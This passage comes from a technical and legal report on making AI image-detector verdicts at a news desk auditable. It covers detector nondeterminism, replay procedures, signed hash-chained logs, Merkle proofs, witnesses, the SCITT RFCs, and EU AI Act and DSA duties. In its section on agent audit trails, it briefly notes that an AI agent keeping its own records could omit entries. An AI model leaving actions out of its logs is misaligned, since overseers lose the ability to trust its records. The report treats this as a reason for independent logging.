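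These differences can change a decision. In *Look Closer* (2026), resizing two genuine photographs to 256 × 256 pixels raised their scores from 0.10 to 0.58 and from 0.41 to 0.92, crossing the detector's threshold of 0.5. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) measured the effect over whole sets of images. One detector's score for ranking fakes made by the generator BigGAN above photographs fell from 0.91 to about 0.53 after a change in preprocessing, and guessing would score 0.5.

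#### Rounding and batching

Even with identical pixels, a graphics processor (GPU) may not produce identical scores. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A neural network performs enormous numbers of additions, and the GPU splits them up in different ways.

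*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the varying order partly to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this for language models. In its test, a GPU repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and produced the same result every time. The lab argues that the order changes because a server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the server.

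Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero so the model always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The 1,000 responses included 80 different versions. All the responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in an open-source server, which a desk could use for models it runs itself.

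If Thinking Machines Lab is right, a desk could probably get identical detector scores by running one picture at a time on the same GPU and software. Some image models use operations that vary between runs, so the desk should first test whether its detector's scores repeat.

#### Different hardware

A fixed batch size doesn't remove differences between GPUs. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that GPU generations round slightly differently and concludes that exact replay requires a single GPU architecture.

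Yuan and colleagues ran four language models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a 30-problem mathematics competition and about 1 point on a 500-problem test. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared. Reasoning models write thousands of words, so one token changed by rounding can alter the rest of the answer. A detector produces its score in one pass, so rounding should normally affect it much less.

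Outputs can also differ in wording but reach the same conclusion. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran a small language model on two GPUs with the same architecture, using a server designed to remove the effect of batch size. The output differed in about 58% of calls, but accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point, and all nine conclusions that the study rechecked stayed the same. This is more reassuring about averages than about an individual picture, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

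*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) reports a small test of a model that reads text and images and runs on a local machine. Each time the researchers repeated the test with the same settings, one or two of the 41 answers changed.

#### Hosted models

An outside company can change a hosted model's hardware, software or numerical precision without telling the desk, and can withdraw the model. Answers can also vary between identical requests, as Kim and colleagues' portrait test showed. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) sent the same video clips to Gemini 2.5 Pro five times. Accuracy averaged 73%, and the best and worst runs differed by 7 points.

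Recording the requested settings isn't enough either. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that none of the three hosted providers it tested honoured a seed, the setting meant to make a model's random choices repeatable. According to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), the company's reasoning model accepts a temperature setting without an error but ignores it. A record with "temperature: 0" could therefore describe an instruction that had no effect.

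### Which steps can be replayed

| Step | Replay | What the desk has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hashes of file and record | Bit for bit | The original bytes and the canonical record |
| Metadata and perceptual hash | Bit for bit | The same parser, decoder and resizing software |
| C2PA validation | Bit for bit | The validator, and the list of trusted signers and certificate status from that day |
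| Calibration and routing | Bit for bit | The code, parameters, policy, review cost and random number |
| Detector on the desk's own machine | Within a tolerance | The model weights, software and type of GPU |
| Multimodal model on the desk's own machine | Within a tolerance, comparing conclusions rather than wording | The same, plus the full prompt |
| Hosted multimodal model or watermark detector | Documented only | The exact request and response |
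| Reverse image search | Documented only | The result list and copies of the important pages |
| Human judgment | Documented only | The reviewer's timed answers and reasons |

A search can give a different result the next day because the search engine has updated its index or someone has deleted a page. In the bus example, the three-year-old post is the most important evidence, so the editor should save it immediately, preferably both locally and in an independent web archive, because an auditor might reasonably distrust a copy that exists only on the desk's own computers.

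Human judgment can't be rerun like software, because the same editor may remember the case and a different editor would bring their own judgment. A second review can show whether two people agree, but it can't reproduce what the first reviewer was thinking.

### A replay procedure

Nobody seems to have tested a replay procedure for a news desk, so this one is a proposal:

1. Put the record in canonical form, hash it and compare the result with the logged hash. The signature and receipt need their own checks.
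2. Hash the archived picture. If it doesn't match the record, stop.
3. Load the recorded software, model weights and policy, and check their hashes too.
4. Rerun the exact steps before the detector, and compare every result.
5. Prepare the picture for the detector and hash the pixels. If that hash differs from the record, the problem lies in decoding or resizing, not in the GPU.
6. Run the detector and compare the new logit with the recorded one. For a multimodal model on the desk's own machine, compare the conclusion.
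7. For hosted models and searches, check the saved responses against their hashes and use those responses in the later steps.
8. Calculate the probability and route twice, once from the recorded logit and once from the new one.

A case passes if every exact step matches, the new logit is within the tolerance, any local multimodal model reaches the recorded conclusion, no saved response is missing, and both calculations in step 8 give the recorded route. The calculation from the recorded logit must also reproduce the recorded probability exactly. A pass means the software behaved as recorded, but the verdict can still be wrong.

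The desk has to set the tolerance before the audit. It could run 1,000 archived pictures on both the production and replay machines under normal load, then choose a limit, such as a difference of 0.01 in the logit. If a fresh set of 1,000 pictures produces no larger difference, the desk can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of similar pictures would exceed the limit. Logits work better than scores because scores near 0 or 1 barely change even when the logit changes a lot.

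Suppose the bus picture gets a logit of −1.197 on replay instead of −1.2. The probability stays at 0.41% and the route doesn't change, so the case passes. The same shift could raise another picture's probability from 0.998% to 1.002%, over the clearing limit. The desk should report that case as borderline rather than failed, because the detector was within its tolerance and the picture was close to the limit.

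### What to archive when a hosted model can't be kept

*VisInject* (2026), a study of attacks on models that read images, is a useful example. It saved the responses of the hosted model that judged its results, so anyone can regenerate all 147 result files without contacting the provider. A strict mode stops the replay if a response is missing. Researchers can also resend the requests or give the same task to another model. Replaying saved responses tests every step after the model's answer, but it can't show that the model would answer the same way again.

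For each call to a hosted model, the desk should archive:

- The full prompt, including examples, and the exact image bytes sent, since the software may have resized the original.
- The requested settings, with a copy of the provider's documentation on which of them take effect.
- The complete response, the model name and version returned, the provider's request number and the time.
- The token probabilities, if the provider supplies them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies variation in these probabilities rather than in the final text. They can show that a model almost chose "fake" even though its answer was "real".

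The desk could also send the same 100 labelled pictures to the model every week. If the number of changed answers rises well above the usual variation between runs, the provider has probably changed something, and the desk should recalibrate. After the provider withdraws the model, these results are the best remaining evidence of how it behaved around the time of a disputed decision.

If the model is still available, an auditor can repeat the request 20 times. If none of the answers matches the recorded one, that answer now probably occurs in less than 14% of runs. The model may have changed, or the record may be false, and the auditor can't tell which from the repeated requests. For accusations, it seems worth running a second model on the desk's own machines at the time of the decision, so that the auditor has at least one model to replay.

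## Signing, timestamping and logging the records

Replaying a record can't reveal that someone rewrote it and changed the archive to match. Suppose the photographer's original of the burning bus reached the desk on the first day and the editor overlooked it. Three weeks later, a colleague who wants to hide the mistake could delete the original, remove every mention of it from the record and hash the record again. Every remaining step would still replay correctly.

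Outsiders can detect such changes only if the desk gives them evidence it can't alter later. It can add the protections one at a time, starting with a signature.

### Signatures and separate keys

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a record, the software hashes the record's canonical form and computes the signature from that hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the record. If a single character of the record changes, the check fails. Nobody without the private key can make a new signature that passes.

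A valid signature shows which key was used to sign a record, but not who used it. If the pipeline signs everything with one key, an administrator can enter a verdict under the name of reviewer R-07 and the pipeline will sign it. The reviewer should therefore have her own key, ideally on a small device that signs only when she touches it. The pipeline signs the checks and the routing with its key, and the reviewer uses hers to sign her judgments, reasons and verdict, together with the hash of the pipeline's part, so that nobody can attach her signature to different evidence.

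The program that runs the checks shouldn't have access to the signing key either. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for AI agents, lets an agent write its own records at the two lowest trust levels. At higher levels, it recommends a separate recorder with its own key, because an agent that records itself could leave things out. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) proposes that the platform running the log should sign all entries with a key that the agents don't control. Sharif assumes that a separate recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records, which seems too optimistic if the same manager controls both the agent and the recorder.

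The desk can still sign an altered version of its own record. Both versions then have valid signatures, and nothing in them reliably shows which came first.

### Linking the records in a hash chain

In a hash chain, every record includes the hash of the record before it. Sharif's formula is:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(canonical form of record N − 1)

The hash also covers the previous record's signature. If someone alters record 4,182, its hash no longer matches the value stored in record 4,183. Correcting that value changes the hash of record 4,183, which then no longer matches the value stored in record 4,184, and so on to the end of the chain.

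The desk has the records and the signing key, so it can correct all the later records. Three weeks after the bus picture arrived, that means new hashes and signatures for about 216,000 records. An ordinary computer can produce these within minutes, and the rebuilt chain then passes every check.

The end of the chain is even easier to change, because removing the last 50 records breaks no links. In Sharif's draft, the last record of each session contains the number of records and a hash of all the links. This helps only if someone outside the desk has a copy, so Sharif recommends storing the final hash in a separate append-only system.

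### Getting a timestamp from outside

RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes how to get a timestamp from an outside organisation called a time-stamping authority. The desk sends the authority a hash of the record, so the authority never sees the record itself. The authority adds the current time to the hash, signs both and returns the result as a token.

A token for the newest hash in the chain also covers every earlier record, since each hash depends on all the previous ones. Suppose the desk gets a token every hour and finishes the record of the bus at 10:20. After the desk gets the 11:00 token, the colleague can still rebuild the chain, but can't get an 11:00 token for the new version. Anyone who wants to rewrite a record unnoticed has to do it before the desk gets the next token.

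A token shows that a record existed by a certain time, but not when the desk made the decision. The desk could write a record today about something it decided last week and get a valid token with today's date.

The desk could also keep two chains from the start, only one of which mentions the photographer's original, and get tokens for both. It could later produce whichever suited it. The authority wouldn't notice, because it doesn't compare the hashes it receives.

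### A Merkle tree of eight records

A hash chain is also awkward for outsiders to check. To connect the bus record to the 11:00 token, an auditor needs every record between them, including many unrelated to the bus. A Merkle tree provides much shorter proofs. It combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

The version described here comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. H stands for SHA-256 and ‖ for joining two pieces of data. For a log of eight records, the tree looks like this:

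```
                  R8
            /            \
           E              F
        /     \        /     \
       A       B      C       D
      / \     / \    / \     / \
     h1 h2   h3 h4  h5 h6   h7 h8

h1 = H(0 ‖ record 1), and so on up to h8
A  = H(1 ‖ h1 ‖ h2)     B = H(1 ‖ h3 ‖ h4)
C  = H(1 ‖ h5 ‖ h6)     D = H(1 ‖ h7 ‖ h8)
E  = H(1 ‖ A ‖ B)       F = H(1 ‖ C ‖ D)
R8 = H(1 ‖ E ‖ F)
```

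The 0 or 1 at the start prevents anyone from passing off a hash inside the tree as a record. Computing the root R8 takes 15 hashes.

#### Proving that record 3 is in the log

An auditor who has record 3 and a trusted copy of R8 needs only three more hashes: h4, A and F. She then does the following:

1. Hash record 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get B.
3. Combine A with B to get E.
4. Combine E with F and compare the result with R8.

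If they match, record 3 is in the log exactly as she received it. The three hashes take up 96 bytes and don't directly reveal any other record. She could use h4 to test a guess about what record 4 contains, so the desk should add a long random value to each record.

The proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree below the root. That is 14 hashes (448 bytes) for 10,000 records and 22 hashes (704 bytes) for a year's 3.65 million records.

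#### Proving that a longer log extends the earlier one

When the desk adds records 9 and 10, their hashes combine into G, and the new root is R10 = H(1 ‖ R8 ‖ G). An auditor who kept R8 needs only G to compute R10. If her result matches the root the desk publishes, the first eight records are unchanged and in the same order.

The old root isn't always part of the new tree. If the auditor last checked the log when it had six records, she has R6 = H(1 ‖ E ‖ C). To connect it to R8, she needs C, D and E. She checks that E and C combine to give R6, then combines C with D to get F, and E with F to get R8. Both roots are computed from E and C, so the first six records haven't changed.

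These consistency proofs also stay short. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a log grows from 20 to 104 entries and the proof needs six hashes.

### Witnesses

The desk could still maintain two trees and give one root to a partner newsroom and another to a court. Each would get valid proofs. Engineers call this equivocation. The newsroom and the court would discover it if they compared roots, but they might never do so.

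Independent witnesses can compare the log's roots on behalf of partners and auditors. Whenever the log has a new root, it sends each witness that root and a consistency proof from the last root the witness signed. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new root and keeps a copy. Otherwise, it refuses to sign. Partners and auditors accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

With three witnesses and two signatures required, two conflicting versions need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. One dishonest witness could do that if each honest witness signed a different version. With four witnesses and three signatures required, any two sets of signers have at least two members in common, so one dishonest witness isn't enough. In general, with n witnesses and q required signatures, 2q − n must be larger than the number of dishonest witnesses. Requiring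 more signatures also makes it more likely that offline witnesses will block confirmation. With three out of four required, nobody can confirm a new root while two witnesses are offline.

A rival newsroom, a university and a press council would be reasonable choices. They see only hashes and the size of the log, not the records.

### The IETF standards of June 2026

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, issued two standards for signed statements in append-only logs. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943; Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines the roles and rules. It is often called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. RFC 9942, by Steele and colleagues, defines the receipts. Both are Proposed Standards, the first level on the IETF's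 standards track.

The examples in RFC 9943 concern software, such as a supplier's signed list of the components in a program, but the architecture can also handle statements about other things. A verdict on an image could fit like this:

| Term in RFC 9943 | At the news desk |
|---|---|
| Artifact | The picture |
| Statement | The decision record, including the verdict |
| Issuer | The desk, with separate keys for the pipeline and each reviewer |
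| Subject | An identifier for the picture, which verdicts 1 and 2 share |
| Signed statement | The record with its signature |
| Registration policy | The rules that a record must satisfy to enter the log, such as an approved key |
| Transparency service | The organisation that runs the log |
| Receipt | The service's signed proof that the record is in the log |
| Transparent statement | The signed record with its receipt attached |
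| Relying party | A partner newsroom or an auditor |

When the desk submits a record, the service checks who is submitting it, verifies the signature and applies its registration policy. It then adds the record to the log and returns a receipt. The policy is also a signed entry in the log, and the service must use the latest logged version. An auditor can therefore check whether the service followed the rules in force at the time.

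RFC 9943 also allows the desk to sign and send a hash of the record instead of the whole record. RFC 9995, published in July 2026, standardises a format for this that includes the hash algorithm's name and, optionally, the location of the original. Keeping the record out of the log also makes it easier to erase personal data later. But the service can't read the record from its hash, so it could enforce a rule such as "an accusation needs two reviewers" only if the desk put the picture's use and the reviewers' identifiers in the readable header.

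RFC 9943 allows only one signer per statement, so the pipeline and the reviewer sign separate statements about the same subject. At the IETF's July meeting in Vienna, Amaury Chamayou of Microsoft presented a proposal for statements with several signatures, according to slides the IETF (2026) published. The service would have to verify every signature and apply its policy to each signer. Statements with several signatures would suit accusations, but they are still a proposal.

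#### Checking a receipt

A receipt for record 3 in the eight-record log contains the tree size (8), the record's position (2, because the standard counts from zero), the three hashes h4, A and F, and the service's signature on the root, R8. The examples leave out R8, and Steele and colleagues recommend this for new formats. The verifier then has to calculate the root from the record and check the signature on the result. If the receipt included the root, poorly written software might check the signature without checking that the record belonged to that root.

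A partner can verify a receipt offline if it already has the service's public key. The receipt also shows how many entries the log had at the time. If the desk kept a separate log for accusations, every receipt from that log would show how many accusations the desk had examined, so one log for all pictures is more discreet.

RFC 9943 requires a log to show everyone the same history, but it leaves the method to the operator. The desk would have to arrange its own witnesses or use a service that has them. It could also register each record with two services. The desk could then deceive a partner who asks for two receipts only if both services cooperated. Participants at the Vienna meeting reported registering the same signed statement with two independent services that used different proof formats, and said that both receipts verified.

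### Drafts for AI audit trails

The IETF has no standard yet for the audit trail of an AI system. The proposals by Sharif and Hood are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless the author updates them. Sharif's current version, from August 2026, gives "Standards Track" as its intended status, but that is the author's aim, not a decision by the IETF. The IETF's page for the first version listed it as an individual draft that was not in any publication process.

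*SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a way to record AI agents' actions under RFC 9943. Emirdag argues that operators can change logs they control, so someone else should keep the evidence. Emirdag's draft expires on 15 October 2026 and Hood's on 27 November.

The IETF may form a working group on auditing AI agents. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a meeting to form one, and the request was still marked "Proposed" on 28 May. In July, the group responsible for RFC 9943 was considering whether to finish its current work and close, or to take on new subjects.

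Developers from seven parties at the Vienna meeting had tried to make their record formats work together. They reported that each party had invented its own rules for turning a record into bytes and an identifier. One project discovered "the hard way" that it had to hash the bytes of an identifier, not the same identifier written as hexadecimal text, which gives a completely different hash. An image desk that works with partners would have to settle such details in writing.

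Sharif's draft requires the system to write the record before it blocks an action or passes it to a person, a rule that is useful even if the draft never becomes a standard. A record written afterwards can't prove that the check came before the action. At the desk, the software could log each routing decision before acting on it, and log the reviewer's first judgment before showing her the detector's score.

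For now, it seems sensible to use the two RFCs for signatures and receipts and to borrow fields from the drafts where they help. The desk should note which draft version it followed, since the next one may change the fields.

### Stolen keys and key rotation

Someone who steals the pipeline's key can sign false records in the desk's name. The key is safer in a hardware security module, a device that signs data but doesn't let anyone copy the key. An intruder who controls the pipeline could still use the device to sign false records, but only until they lose access. RFC 9943 also tells issuers and log operators to use each key for only one purpose and to replace keys regularly.

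Suppose the desk discovers on 20 October that its key was stolen, and is sure only that the key was safe until 12 October. Records already in the log on the 12th can still be trusted, because the thief can't insert a backdated record under an old root. About 80,000 records from the following eight days are in doubt, though around 8,400 of them also have a reviewer's signature, which the thief would need another key to forge. The desk should publish the dates, revoke the key and compare the remaining records with its archive.

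Birkholz and colleagues allow a log operator whose key has been stolen to roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts with a new key. To a witness, this looks like tampering, because the new root doesn't extend the one the witness signed. The operator should explain the rollback publicly, have witnesses approve the restart, and keep the discarded entries so that nobody can use a supposed theft as an excuse to remove an embarrassing record.

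To replace a key on schedule, the desk signs the new public key with the old private key, logs the change and keeps the old public key. An auditor checks whether a key was valid when the record entered the log, not whether it is valid today. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an expired signature may fail to verify even though nothing is wrong with the signed item. When a reviewer leaves, the desk should revoke her key from that day without casting doubt on her earlier verdicts.

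#### When a signature algorithm becomes unsafe

Records may need to outlast the algorithms that protect them. The examples in both RFCs use ECDSA signatures, which a large enough quantum computer could forge. A forger could then sign a new record with an old date, and the signature alone wouldn't reveal the forgery. SHA-256 is less vulnerable to such a computer.

The desk can prevent this by renewing the protection before anyone breaks the old algorithm. It asks an authority that uses a stronger algorithm for a new timestamp covering the record, its signature and its receipt. The new timestamp later shows that the old signature existed while forgery was still infeasible.

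If the hash function is the weak part, the desk must rehash the original records with a new one. Signing the old hashes isn't enough, because someone might be able to create two records with the same old hash. A new Merkle tree over the whole archive needs only one timestamp, for its root.

Steele and colleagues recommend choosing a signature algorithm that uses the same hash function as the tree. This leaves fewer components that can fail, but a serious flaw in SHA-256 would damage both the signatures and the tree.

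### When the log is unreachable

A log outage shouldn't necessarily stop the news desk from publishing. The desk could decide based on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be, as it does when routing pictures. An accusation would wait until its record has a receipt, while a reader's sunset photo could go into the weather gallery with its record marked "receipt pending".

During a log outage, the pipeline keeps signing and chaining records and stores them in a queue. Because the pipeline could rewrite the queued records before submitting them, it should get RFC 3161 timestamps for the newest hash from a separate provider. If the pipeline itself crashes, it should add a record of the gap when it restarts, as Sharif's draft requires.

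In July 2026, the standard interface for submitting records was awaiting publication, according to the IETF's slides. A service can return either a receipt immediately or an address where the desk can request one later. That address isn't proof of entry, because registration isn't complete until the service can issue a receipt. If the service is too busy, its response can include how long to wait before retrying.

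The desk should set a time limit, perhaps one hour, after which someone has to look into a missing receipt. It should also compare its list of outages with the log operator's. Otherwise a dishonest employee could invent an outage to gain time to change records.

### Records that never reach the log

Even a log that works perfectly can be incomplete because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, issuers can refuse to register a statement or submit only some of those they make. Partners can protect themselves by ignoring any verdict without a receipt, but this doesn't reveal verdicts the desk withheld.

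Sequence numbers are a partial solution. A server outside the verification team's control numbers each picture on arrival, before any check runs. It logs the number with the file's hash and sends the number to whoever submitted the picture. At the end of each day, it also logs the total.

Suppose the desk issued numbers 1 to 10,000 and the log has decision records for 9,996 of them. Three of the other four pictures are recorded in the log as still waiting for a reviewer. The fourth has no entry after its arrival, so somebody has to explain what happened to it. The desk should count distinct picture numbers rather than records, because the bus picture has two records, one for each verdict.

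Senders can also check the log. The reader who submitted the bus picture received number 4,182 and can ask for proof that the log contains a decision about that picture. A partner could send in test pictures under ordinary names. If the desk were dropping 5% of records at random, 60 test pictures would reveal at least one omission about 95% of the time. They would probably not reveal omissions if the desk hid only its embarrassing mistakes.

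The counts can't include a picture that never reached the server. An editor might receive one in a private chat and reject it without telling anyone. Someone could also run a picture through the detector several times on another computer and log only the most convenient result.

None of these protections shows that the desk recorded every decision, or that a verdict is right. If the editor wrongly concludes that the bus burned that morning, her signature will still be valid, the witnesses will still sign the root, and her record will still have a valid receipt.

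### Which attacks each protection exposes

| Attack | What exposes it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider edits a stored record | The signature | Stealing the key |
| An administrator invents a reviewer's verdict | The reviewer's own key | Pressuring her to sign |
| The desk edits one old record and signs it again | The hash chain | Rebuilding the whole chain |
| The desk rebuilds the chain | An outside timestamp on the old chain | Rewriting records made since the last timestamp |
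| The desk removes or changes a record already in the log | A consistency proof from an earlier root | Showing different people different logs |
| The desk shows two versions of the log | Witnesses | Colluding with enough witnesses |
| A thief signs a backdated record | Its absence from earlier roots | Signing records with current dates until the desk revokes the key |
| A forger breaks an old signature algorithm | A newer timestamp on the genuine records | Forging records that the desk didn't renew in time |
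| Someone drops a picture after it arrives | Sequence numbers and the daily count | Giving a false reason for the gap |
| Someone keeps a picture away from the intake server | Nothing in the log, though a sender may complain | Deciding without any record |
| An editor signs a wrong verdict | Nothing in the log | Only a new review or new evidence can reveal the error |

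## Legal duties, retention and privacy

The news desk would sign and log its verdicts mostly by choice. The EU AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems, and checking pictures for fakes doesn't in itself make a system high-risk. Vendors of logging software still like to cite the Act. For example, Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), written by a developer who is building a signing tool, tells readers that their AI agent is "probably high-risk", but acknowledges that the Act doesn't require tamper-proof logs.

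### Which uses are high-risk

The Act classifies most systems by their intended use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists neither newsroom verification nor a platform's labels for manipulated pictures. Three entries could cover image checks when police and prosecutors evaluate the reliability of evidence, when immigration authorities do the same for asylum, visa or residence applications, and when courts use AI to help interpret facts.

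An insurer's check of a photograph of a dented car isn't on the list either, because the insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An insurer might therefore still be breaking the rule if its staff approve every refusal that a detector suggests.

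For police work, AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* gives examples:

| Police use of the software | Status under the evidence entry |
|---|---|
| Checking whether security footage or phone pictures are altered or deepfakes | High-risk |
| Assessing authenticity from metadata and flagging items for closer human examination | High-risk |
| Sorting material into categories without affecting the assessment of its reliability | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
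| Enhancing images or recovering deleted ones | Not covered |
| Screening for child sexual abuse images and sorting them into new, known and deepfake | Not covered |

The second example matters most for triage because it shows that a police system remains high-risk even if it sends doubtful pictures to a person. The examples aren't law, though. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the Commission's classification guidelines aren't binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

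A news desk that gives police a picture and its verdict on it probably isn't evaluating evidence on their behalf, but a laboratory that police hire to check pictures might be. A police force that uses an ordinary newsroom detector on evidence may take on the legal duties of the detector's maker, because Article 25 applies those duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one.

### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

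The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it:

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The article doesn't mention signatures, hash chains or Merkle trees. It prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd.
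- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require the software to hide its score until the reviewer has answered, although that would probably help more than a warning.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
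- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Other laws, especially on data protection, can override the six-month minimum. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't oblige police to have two examiners check a suspected deepfake.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by that date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that buys a forensic tool in 2026 may therefore have almost four years before the tool must comply.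 It is unclear whether retraining a detector on a new generator would count as a significant change and require it to comply sooner.

The desk may get more help from a duty that already applies to companies that provide AI generators. Since 2 August 2026, they have had to mark their output in a machine-readable way, though generators already on the market had until 2 December (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The desk's watermark and provenance checks should find more fakes as a result, but not those from people who remove the marks or use generators that don't comply.

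### The unfinished logging standards

Providers that follow a harmonised standard, which the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026. It covers quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports, but not logging.

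In mid-November, the StandICT catalogue still listed ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. Smith explains that this standard provides the technical basis, and that prEN 18229-1, CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework*, connects it to the Act. The CEN draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. That would leave providers about six months before the high-risk duties begin. Legal 500 warns them not to expect another extension, because the new dates don't depend on the standards.

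In CEN's draft, traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct how the system was working. The logs must let an authority check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a weaker requirement than replay, since nobody has to reproduce a particular score. But if the harm from a mistake would be irreversible, the draft requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and its cause. For a photograph used in a criminal case, that could be years.

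### What platforms owe their users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms whatever software they use. Under Article 17, a service that removes or demotes a user's post because it is illegal or breaks the service's rules must give the user specific reasons. These include the facts, the legal or contractual ground, the role of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. If a platform had demoted the burning bus post, its statement might read:

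> We are showing your post to fewer people in the EU, with no end date, because the caption is false and breaks section 4 of our rules. The photograph shows a fire that happened in another country three years ago. Software selected the post for review, and a person made the decision. You can complain to us free of charge within six months, go to an out-of-court dispute body, or go to court.

Most of this could come from the decision record. It is less clear whether a "manipulated" label alone requires a statement, because a label doesn't necessarily hide anything. But the Commission's public database of these statements has a category for labelled content, so it seems safer to send a statement.

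Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires regular public reports on moderation. A platform that uses automated tools must describe their purpose and safeguards and give indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate. The article doesn't define those indicators. A useful report would include the recall, the false-positive rate and the share of flags that are correct, since overall accuracy can be high even when there are many false alarms.

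Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to complain about a decision. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and a platform can't decide complaints by automated means alone. The DSA has no such general rule for the first decision, so software can demote a picture before anyone looks at it. Small companies are mostly exempt from the reporting and complaint duties, but not from giving reasons.

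### A 48-hour limit in the United States

The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, covers intimate pictures published without consent. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule.

The 48 hours include nights and weekends. If a request arrives at six on Friday evening, a team that works only on weekdays won't see it before the deadline. The platform needs weekend staff and a separate queue for these requests, or it has to remove the picture by default. The law encourages removal, because it protects platforms that take down a lawful picture in good faith and doesn't require an appeal process. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have warned that people could use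 the law to suppress lawful pictures.

A detector helps little here because the rule covers both genuine and AI-generated pictures. The reviewer has to establish whether the request is valid, whether the picture is intimate and whether it shows the person who complained. She shouldn't spend the 48 hours trying to identify the generator.

### Disputed images in US courts

Images are fairly easy to authenticate in US federal courts, because Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the image is what the lawyer says it is. Since 2017, Rule 902 has also allowed a qualified person to certify in writing, for example with a hash, that a digital copy matches the original. The desk's hashes could therefore save it from sending a witness, but the other side can still argue that the original is fake. The reviewer's written verdict is an out-of-court statement, so it may need an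 exception to the hearsay rule.

A proposed Rule 707 would cover machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The court would have to apply the same tests as for expert testimony, including whether the method is reliable and whether someone applied it reliably to the case. Public comment closed in February 2026. The rule can't take effect before December 2027, because the Supreme Court must send new rules to Congress by 1 May of the year they take effect.

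The committee that drafts the rules has also considered a Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes. The party challenging a picture would first need evidence that AI had fabricated it, and the other party would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. Because of that first step, lawyers couldn't exploit the liar's dividend by simply calling a genuine picture fake. In 2025 the committee kept this draft in reserve and didn't publish it for comment.

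### How long to keep pictures and records

The GDPR allows the desk to keep personal data only as long as the purpose for holding it requires, even though an auditor wants the desk to keep everything. Under the draft logging standard, as VDE summarises it, only logs with a regulatory or legal purpose need long-term storage, and outsiders should get access only if they can keep the logs secure and delete them when no longer needed.

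The last column below is design advice, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to each country:

| Material | Legal constraint | Suggested period |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk system | At least six months under the AI Act | Longer if harm may come to light late |
| Record of a platform's restriction | Users have at least six months to complain | Until that period and any complaint have ended |
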